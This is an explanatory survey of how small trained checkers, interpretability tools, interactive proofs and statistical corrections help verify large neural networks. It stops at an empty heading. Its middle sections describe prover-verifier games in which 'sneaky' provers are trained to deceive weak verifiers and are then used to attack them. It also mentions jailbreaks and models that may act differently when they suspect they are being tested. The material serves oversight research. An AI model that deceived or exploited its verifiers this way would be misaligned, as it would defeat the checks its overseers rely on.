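# Small trained checkers for large neural networks, and what mechanistic interpretability adds to them

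## What does it mean for a small trained checker to verify a large network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training adjusts until the function does well on examples. No one writes the resulting program, and its designers usually cannot tell from the weights how often it will go wrong. Verifying a network means establishing facts such as how accurate it is, how often it produces harmful text, or whether it can produce harmful text at all. The large language models behind chatbots accept too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Researchers have therefore trained separate components, called checkers, to help verify networks. A checker is usually much smaller than the network it checks. Some checkers grade the network's answers, others detect signals in its internal calculations, and a few serve as parts of a mathematical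 proof about it.

"Verify" is a loose word, though, and the claims that go under it differ a great deal in strength.

### Estimates, bounds and certificates

Write M for the network, x for an input and M(x) for the output. Let D be a probability distribution over inputs (the requests users send in a typical week, say), and let f be a score that is 1 when the output is right for x and 0 when it is wrong. The average performance is then

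s = E[f(M(x))], with x drawn from D,

where E stands for the average over D. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this template and look for a number b for which they can prove that s ≥ b. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, come at the same quantity from the side of failure. They take a yes-or-no property C that equals 1 when the output is bad, and ask for the probability that C(M(x)) = 1. Both are average-case questions, and an answer holds only for the D in question. A worst-case claim has no D in it. It asserts that C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in some set of inputs, so a single bad input refutes it, however rare.

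Gross and colleagues trained a network to take four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. It has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Suppose someone wants to know how accurate it is.

The form of verification that needs the least computation is an estimate of the network's accuracy. If the network is right on 998 of 1,000 random inputs, the estimate is 99.8%. This is probably close to the true accuracy, but it comes with no limit on how wrong it might be.

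A statistical bound adds such a limit. If the network makes no mistakes on 3,000 random inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 0.1% of inputs. This conclusion can still be false, because the sample may have missed the failures by chance. The 95% means that the procedure gives a false bound at most one time in twenty.

A certificate is a computed bound together with an argument that the bound must hold for the stated inputs. For a network this small, the argument can be as simple as running all 16.8 million possible inputs and counting the correct answers. Gross and colleagues did this for 151 copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, and found an average accuracy of 99.92%. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, but that bound is vacuous because it holds for every network. Compact proofs fall between these extremes,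 using knowledge of how the network works to reach a useful bound with much less computation than running every input.

Even the exact figure describes only average performance. A network that is right 99.92% of the time is wrong on roughly 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Those errors hardly matter if the inputs arrive at random, but they are all that matters if someone is choosing inputs to make the network fail. People do this to language models every day with "jailbreaks", prompts crafted to get around a model's refusals. Wu and Hilton say they study rare outputs because training minimises the average error, which leaves room for very bad behaviour on rare inputs, and a change in the distribution can make those inputs much more common.

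A certificate can also show that the probability of harm is at least a certain value. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study the chance that a language model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The model builds a reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each at random from probabilities it has just computed. All possible replies form a tree, and the probability of any one reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The sum of the probabilities of the harmful replies found so far cannot exceed the true probability of harm. The tree is too big to search in full, so the method uses a direction in the model's internal activity, computed from sample harmful and harmless replies, to steer the search towards branches likely to lead to harmful replies.

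This design is useful because the learned direction only guides the search. A poor direction pushes the bound towards zero but does not make it false. This property, called soundness, means that the procedure does not accept a false claim, or does so only with a small stated probability. The proof assumes that the classifier that labels replies as harmful is right, so soundness holds only relative to that classifier. A lower bound on harm can show that a model poses at least a certain level of danger, but it can never show that the model is safe.

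The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, thinks that checkers of large networks will have to settle for estimates instead of certificates. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and must assume the worst about each. ARC would rather presume that there is no interaction until somebody points one out, and then revise the estimate. This gives up the guarantee, but the estimate is usually much closer to the truth than a proven bound.

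### The baseline: testing on random samples

Every method has to beat sampling, which means drawing N inputs from D, running the network on each, and averaging the scores. For a right-or-wrong score, the typical error of this average is √(s(1−s)/N), which is never more than 1/(2√N). The error shrinks like 1/√N, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* puts this in terms of the runs needed for a given error. An error of ε, measured in standard deviations of the score, requires about 1/ε² runs. A tester needs about 10,000 runs to notice that a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs when a naive argument predicts 50%.

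Sampling is harder to beat than it looks, because that formula doesn't depend on the network's size and the tester doesn't need to understand the network's internals. A bigger network takes more compute per run, but the number of runs stays the same.

Testing is poor at detecting rare failures. If a network fails with probability p, the chance that it passes N tests in a row is (1−p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/N, so if the network passes all N tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial had.

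Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the consequences for safety tests of language models. A clean run on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests, bounds the failure rate at 0.57%. Kaur also calculates how often a faulty model would pass without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
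|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 cases would still pass 3,000 tests in a row about 5% of the time, so 3,000 clean tests are barely enough to rule out that failure rate. A model that fails once in 10,000 would pass them all about 74% of the time, so the clean record is almost no evidence against failures that rare.

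These figures also assume that the tests are independent and come from the distribution people care about, and neither assumption is safe. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur calculates that when prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 among their results, the effective size of a test set is about 29% of its nominal size. A clean result on one set of inputs also places no limit on the failure rate for another, unless there is some further reason to think the two sets are alike.

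For a model with many users, one failure in 10,000 is not especially rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which would take too many samples to measure by plain sampling, and notes that such events are certain to happen eventually when a model is used at a large scale. To get true values in this range for testing their own methods, Wu and Hilton ran each of three tiny transformers, the deepest with four layers, on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each distribution they studied. That is impractical for a frontier model, which is why researchers are interested in mechanistic estimates, where a network's average output is deduced from its weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that does this without running the network.

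### What there is to read inside a transformer

Any method that does better than sampling needs extra information, and most methods in this field get it from inside the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and interpretability researchers generally use the account of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A transformer first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds another vector to it, and the running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, because a layer can affect later layers only through what it adds to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

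The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. In each head, the query-key (QK) circuit determines which positions to take information from, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what to copy and how it affects the output. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It passes the vector through simple nonlinear units called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

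A trained network's weights are the same for every input, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, depend on the input. Black-box methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights, its activations or both.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from these numbers what procedure a network has learned. Elhage and colleagues compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The splitting is already difficult because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which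 works as long as only a few features are active at a time.

Five of the field's tools come up repeatedly.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a property of the input or answer from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating probes only as a source of hypotheses.

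A circuit is a part of the network that, according to some explanation, carries out a particular behaviour. In the four-number network, Gross and colleagues found an attention head that gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, which is enough for the network to output the largest number.

A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that reconstructs the activations at one place in a model. An encoder turns the activation vector a into a longer list of features u = σ(Wa + b), where σ is a nonlinear function. A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from u. Training keeps most entries of u at zero, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

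A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the activations going into a layer and predicts those of the next layer or layers. It therefore imitates a step of the computation, while a sparse autoencoder only redescribes the activations at one point.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which connects many layers to a single list of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a version of it inside a proof. In that version, each layer has its own encoder, the encoders' outputs add up to one feature list, and a separate decoder for each layer rebuilds that layer's activations from that list.

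Autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are all replacement networks, which means researchers can substitute their output for the model's own activations and see what changes. The smaller the change, the more faithful the replacement, and so far faithfulness has often been poor. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

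### Where a small trained part can enter, and whether it is small

The most familiar checkers work at the output, judging the network's answers. They need no access to the network's internals, and their theoretical basis is interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a much stronger prover. In practice the checker is not always weak or small. Nazeri and colleagues allow it to be a larger language model than the one it tests, and ARC imagines a detector for catastrophic outputs that combines several copies of GPT-5.

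A checker can instead read the network's activations, and such a checker can be very small. For example, a linear probe on a residual stream 768 numbers wide has 769 parameters.

A proof can use a replacement network in place of layers that are too complicated to reason about directly. The replacement has a simpler structure, but it does not save space. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a language model of about 33 million parameters and a crosscoder with 1,536 features that connects to the model at 17 points. If all 17 points are 768 wide, the crosscoder's encoders and decoders together have about 40 million weights, more than the model itself. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse dictionaries typically have more parameters than the layer they describe.

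Finally, a learned part can supply advice to an estimator that works from the weights. ARC hopes to monitor a network's training, note each piece of structure as it forms, and give the estimator a formal description of it. The description need not be short or make sense to a human. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC allows it to be as large as the network and would accept spending as much computation on finding it as on training the network.

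## How can a checker weaker than the model judge its answers?

For many problems, checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Suppose a model reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but they do not rule out a larger common divisor. The model can rule it out by supplying two more numbers, −3 and 7, for which

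(−3) × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. The checker only has to multiply, add and divide. It doesn't need a method for finding the greatest common divisor or the numbers −3 and 7, which are called Bézout coefficients. A wrong answer can't pass this test. If the model had answered 7, which also divides both numbers, no whole-number coefficients would have worked, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 21.

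How much work the checker saves depends on the problem. It saves little on greatest common divisors, because there are fast methods for finding them. The saving is much larger for factoring, because finding the factors of a number several hundred digits long is generally hard, while a computer can multiply the proposed factors together in a fraction of a second.

### Interactive proofs

The Bézout coefficients are a proof in a single message. An interactive proof is a conversation between a strong prover, which nobody has to trust, and a weak verifier, which can ask questions and choose them at random. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define it for a model's answers. Let F(x) be the correct output for input x. The verifier receives x and a claimed output y, exchanges messages with the prover, and then accepts or rejects. It must meet two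 conditions:

- Completeness: there is an honest prover that gets the verifier to accept F(x), for every x.
- Soundness: if y is not F(x), the verifier accepts with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does.

Both are worst-case conditions, and soundness must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power and a full description of the verifier. The verifier must also be faster than the honest prover, since otherwise it could do the whole computation itself.

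Repeating a random check makes δ small. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the example of a prover that claims that two large matrices, A and B, multiply to C. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. For n × n matrices, this takes about 3n² multiplications, against n³ for multiplying A and B by the schoolbook method. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a false claim survives k independent checks with probability at most (1/2)^k. This is below one in a thousand after ten checks and below one in a million after twenty.

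Repetition works this well only if each check has a good chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule that must meet J requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule violates one requirement, checking a requirement at random finds the violation with probability 1/J. With 200 requirements, it would take 598 independent random checks to bring the chance of missing the violation below 5%, so checking all 200 would be quicker.

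When the prover or the verifier can make mistakes, each extra round also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. Zhang and colleagues assume rates of human error and calculate bounds for a person checking a matrix product by hand. With five random checks, the person accepts a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91.1% of the time. With one complete multiplication, the bounds are 6.2% and 93.8%.

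Interaction also lets a weak verifier check more kinds of claims. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, cites Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

### A fixed verifier and a trained model

Amit and colleagues use an ordinary hand-written program as the verifier, prove that it is sound, and train a model to satisfy it, which they call a self-proving model. In their experiment, they used the greatest common divisor test above to check a transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The model had to produce the divisor and then the coefficients.

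There are several ways to train a model to prove its answers to a verifier. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of accepted proofs. In annotated transcript learning, the examples also include intermediate steps of the calculation. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs and learns from the ones the verifier accepts.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
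|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The two columns differ because the verifier's guarantee is much stronger than the model's. In this experiment δ is zero, so no model can get a wrong divisor accepted, and a user can rely on any answer that passes. The model's ability to prove its answers holds only on average over the chosen distribution of inputs. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected about 40% of the model's outputs, and nearly all of those contained the right divisor, so a user learns little from a rejection.

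If the verifier accepts a share β of the model's outputs on some distribution, the model's accuracy on that distribution is at least β − δ. A tester has to estimate β from samples but does not need to know any correct answers. However, someone has to design a verifier for each task and prove it sound, and Amit and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task.

### Training the verifier too

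Nobody knows how to write such a verifier for most of what language models do. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of deciding whether a program meets a specification written in English. The alternative is to train the verifier on cases with known answers.

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, found that verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers are easy to deceive. They instead trained the two in a game about yes-or-no questions, which rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to say "yes", whatever the truth. The prover therefore helps when the right answer is "yes" and tries to deceive when it is "no". In one demonstration, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates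 of the plus, or of the most plus-like patch if there was none, and the verifier learned to check whether a blue plus was there.

The order of moves determines whether the game works. If the prover has to commit to a strategy first, its best choice is to send nothing informative, because the verifier would use any information against it. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can pick the rule "always give this answer", which verifies nothing. Anil and colleagues proved that the game works as intended when the verifier commits to a strategy before seeing the question and the prover then responds as well as it can. The stable outcomes of this version, called Stackelberg equilibria, are exactly the complete and sound proof systems.

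Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to models of the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. A single prover played two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky", depending on its prompt. Each round of training went as follows:

1. Collect solutions from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
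2. Train a fresh verifier to give the correct solutions higher scores.
3. Train the prover by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and score highly with the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and score highly.
4. Add the new solutions to the collection and start the next round.

In the theoretical version of the game, let h(x) be the helpful solution to problem x and d(x) the deceptive one. Let v be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, and let c be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The verifier's loss is

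L = ½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[ℓ(v(x, d(x)), c(x, d(x)))],

where ℓ is zero only when the score equals the truth. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues used a variant that compares pairs of solutions to the same problem.

Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier that small cannot do the task at all. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round. They suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

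They then attacked the verifiers with newly trained sneaky provers. After the first round, no attack beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size stayed exploitable until four rounds later.

### The guarantee that a trained verifier loses

Those attacks provide evidence only about particular provers, whereas arithmetic guarantees that the greatest common divisor test is sound against every possible prover. No comparable proof exists for a trained verifier, which is itself a neural network. Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against provers of the same model family, and acknowledge that there is no simple way to test even that.

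The equilibrium theorems do not restore the guarantee. Kirchner and colleagues also proved such a theorem, but it assumes that the prover can be any deterministic function, while a language model produces random text and can represent only some functions. Training may also stop well short of an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day showed that equilibria in the game of Anil and colleagues no longer match sound proofs when the game's assumptions are relaxed. In their own version, the verifier can ask several questions, and its loss is its error on the worst input instead of its average error. Equilibria then match sound proofs again, but a finite training set may not contain the worst input.

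Hammond and Adam-Day tested their protocols on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Their best protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. A later change to the training method made the lone verifier much more accurate but made little difference to the interactive protocols, which suggests that part of the original gain came from a weak baseline. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

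### The legibility tax and the decoupled game

Kirchner and colleagues also hoped that solutions a small model can check would be easier for people to check, so they gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard to follow, and the contractors grew slower and less accurate. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the starting model's, but it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss called the "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

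Kim and Lee attribute the tax to requiring one model to be both correct and checkable. In their version, published in February 2026, they train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and writes a convincing argument for a different one.

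Their theorem covers the game in which the verifier commits first. The game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful, the verifier accepts all of its correct solutions, and no argument for a wrong answer scores above zero. In the main step of the proof, the verifier's loss must be zero at equilibrium because a perfect verifier would have zero loss. If some wrong argument could earn a positive score, the sneaky translator would switch to it, and the loss would no longer be zero. This assumes that a perfect verifier is among the available choices, which is doubtful when the verifier is a small network.

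In the experiment, the solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right and the decoupled system got 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, but this score probably overstates the tax. Their version differed from the original game in several ways, and they concede that another main cause of the low score may be the prover's lack of room to reason before writing its proof.

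The tax disappeared, but it is unclear how much legibility the system gained. Kim and Lee did not test their solutions on people. In one of their sample problems, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The faithful translator's final solution is shorter than before, but it goes from 42 and 126 straight to the answer, 168, and leaves the reader to supply the addition.

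### Language models as verifiers

An existing language model can also check answers without special training. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model could accept the argument, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. An answer counts as reliable if the second model accepts it and the first model never changed it.

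This worked fairly well on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 77% of answers counted as reliable. Of these, 84.2% were correct, compared with 52.2% of the rest. A simpler method, asking Sonnet each question eight times and checking whether the answers agreed, did better. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. But this took eight model calls per question, while the verifier method took about three. The two methods also caught different errors, and answers that both approved were correct 96.3% of the time.

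On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair did worse than useless. The answers that Haiku accepted were right 15.2% of the time, about 7 percentage points less often than the others. Sedoc and colleagues explain that Haiku knew too little to challenge the hardest arguments, so it accepted them. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, did much better overall but not in every field:

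| Field | Questions | Correct, among accepted and unchanged | Correct, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 26 | 77.8% | 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 89 | 76.7% | 27.6% |
| Computer science and AI | 66 | 68.6% | 32.3% |
| Humanities and social science | 79 | 61.9% | 37.8% |
| Biology and medicine | 147 | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Physics | 37 | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 25 | 31.2% | 55.6% |

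In engineering, accepted answers were right less often than the others (5 of 16, compared with 5 of 9), though the sample was only 25 answers. In physics, accepted answers were more likely to be right, but two thirds of them were still wrong. Sedoc and colleagues think a verifier can often spot a broken step in an argument without subject knowledge, but needs such knowledge to detect a false fact stated with confidence.

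These tests also assume that the prover argues for the answer it thinks is best. Zhang and colleagues later told provers to defend wrong answers, and the verifier rejected most of those answers. But by the researchers' own standard, a model's approval of a claim is evidence only if there is a known limit on the chance that it would approve a false one, whatever strategy the prover uses. No one has established such a limit for a language model.

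### What doubly-efficient proofs need

Classical interactive proofs allow the honest prover unlimited computing power, which no AI model has. In a doubly-efficient proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), and the verifier is much faster than the prover. Amit and colleagues note that such proofs exist for broad classes of computation, including those that split well into parallel steps, with verifiers that need little more time than it takes to read the input.

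However, the task must be a precisely defined computation. Running a neural network is one, but a proof that the network was run correctly shows only that the answer came from that network, not that it is right. The questions people most want settled often depend on human judgment or on facts from the web. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) model these as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings the verifier can't see. They cite a result that interactive proofs with a single prover cannot efficiently cover all such tasks. If the outcome depends on every oracle answer, the verifier in such a proof has to check them all.

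Chen and colleagues get around this in two special cases. In the first, the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change, and the verifier in one of their protocols then needs only about 1/ε spot checks. In the second, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, a simple kind of algebraic formula, and one query is enough. Both protocols are "arguments", meaning they are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. The first condition is demanding. A long legal contract, one of their motivating examples, fails it if a single bad clause can ruin the contract, and spot checks could easily miss that clause.

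An older proposal, debate, has two AI models argue opposite sides before a weak judge. Debate can handle oracles in general, but Chen and colleagues object that it requires two equally capable models and that one of them be honest.

### One answer at a time

All of these methods judge a single answer to a single input, so even a sound verdict doesn't show how the model will do on the next question. Estimating the model's overall error rate requires many verdicts on sampled inputs and a correction for the checker's mistakes. A trained verifier's accuracy can also fall once people use its scores to select answers or to train the model further.

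The methods also need tasks whose answers someone can check. Amit and colleagues start from a precise definition of the correct output, and the prover-verifier games for mathematics train on problems with known solutions. Many questions about a model's safety have neither, such as whether it would behave the same way if it did not suspect it was being tested. A correct answer to a mathematics problem gives almost no information about this behavior, which is one reason some researchers build checkers that read the model's activations instead.

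## How do a checker's fallible verdicts become an estimate with error bars?

Suppose a checker examines 10,000 of a model's outputs and flags 800 as failures. The flag rate is 8%, but the model's failure rate is probably different because the checker makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it passes. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the checker misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs.

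Let θ be the true failure rate and p the flag rate. Flags come from both groups, so

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example this is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Roughly 480 of the 800 flags were false alarms, and the checker missed about 35 real failures.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. The raw rate is too high when failures are rare and too low when they are common. For the checker above, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the failure rate is one third. Running the checker on more outputs makes the raw rate more precise but doesn't remove this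 bias. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that passed 30% of bad answers and rejected 10% of good ones. With 1,000 test cases, the usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate.

### The error rates are estimates too

Nobody knows a checker's sensitivity and specificity exactly. The developer has to estimate them from a small set of outputs that people have graded, and a small mistake in specificity matters a great deal. With the flag rate at 8% and sensitivity at 0.90, the corrected rate changes as follows:

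| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.0% |
| 0.93 | 1.2% |
| 0.94 | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 0.96 | 4.7% |
| 0.97 | 5.7% |
| 0.98 | 6.8% |

If the developer measures specificity on 200 acceptable outputs and gets 0.95, the 95% interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.98, which covers the full range of specificities in the table. Sensitivity matters much less here, since raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 only lowers the estimate from 3.8% to 3.3%.

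The error bars therefore have to include the uncertainty in both rates. Write q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. If the checker judges n outputs, and people have graded m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)² q₀(1−q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1−q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The first term shrinks as the checker judges more outputs, which takes little compute. The other two shrink only if people grade more outputs. The denominator is the square of Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose flags carry no information, so halving J doubles the error bars.

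Using a checker can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. Suppose people grade 500 random outputs and find about 18 failures. In the example, the corrected failure rate then has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the rate among the 500 graded outputs. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than the labels alone, assuming that sensitivity and specificity are equal and the label set is large. Both must exceed about 0.85, and even at 0.95 the true rate must lie between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, did well enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

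*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, made such a correction at a typical scale. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 others (a specificity of 0.968). The study then used these rates to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The specificity is based on three mistakes, and one more would have lowered it by about a percentage point.

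The correction still works if the labelled set contains a different share of failures from the outputs under test, so a developer can collect extra failures on purpose. However, the checker's error rates must be the same in both sets, and they can differ a lot between the models it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no shared set of rates could have fitted both.

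### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction avoids error rates altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a small labelled sample of n cases and a much larger unlabelled sample of N cases from the same distribution. Let y be 1 if the trusted label is "failure" and 0 otherwise, and let f be the checker's verdict in the same form. The estimate is

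(mean of f over the N unlabelled cases) + (mean of y − f over the n labelled cases).

The second term measures the checker's net error. Suppose the checker flags 5.4% of 100,000 unlabelled outputs. On 500 labelled outputs, it misses four failures and raises six false alarms, so the mean of y − f is −2/500, or −0.4 percentage points. Adding this to 5.4% gives an estimate of 5.0%.

This works for any checker, whatever its design or accuracy, as long as the developer finalizes it before using the labels and has not trained it on them. The first term is on average E[f] and the second is on average E[y] − E[f], so E[f] cancels out and leaves E[y], the true failure rate.

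What a good checker buys is a narrower interval. The standard error is

√( Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N ),

and the second term is tiny when N is large. Take a true failure rate of 5%, 500 labels and 100,000 unlabelled cases. The labels alone give a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or 0.97 points. If the checker is wrong on 2% of cases, Var(y − f) is about 0.02 and the standard error falls to 0.64 points. To get the same precision from labels alone, people would have to grade nearly 1,200 outputs instead of 500. (With the same 500 labels, the correction from sensitivity and specificity gives about 0.76, if misses and false alarms are equally common.)

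When failures are rare, Var(y) is close to the failure rate and Var(y − f) is close to the checker's error rate. So the checker helps only if it is wrong less often than the model fails, which is hard to achieve when the model is good. At a failure rate of 1%, the same 98%-accurate checker raises the standard error from 0.44 percentage points to 0.63.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem by giving the checker a weight λ:

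(mean of y, labelled) + λ × (mean of f, unlabelled − mean of f, labelled).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the checker. PPI++ sets λ from the data to minimize the variance, so a bad checker gets a λ near 0. In the 5% example, the best λ is about 0.79 if misses and false alarms are equally common, and the standard error drops a little further, to 0.60 points.

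The correction requires separate labels for each model because it measures the checker's mistakes on that model's outputs. In the biology comparison, Fiedler found that PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but overestimated the difference between them. It put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points, while the true difference was 4.8 points.

### Letting a model answer only when the checker approves

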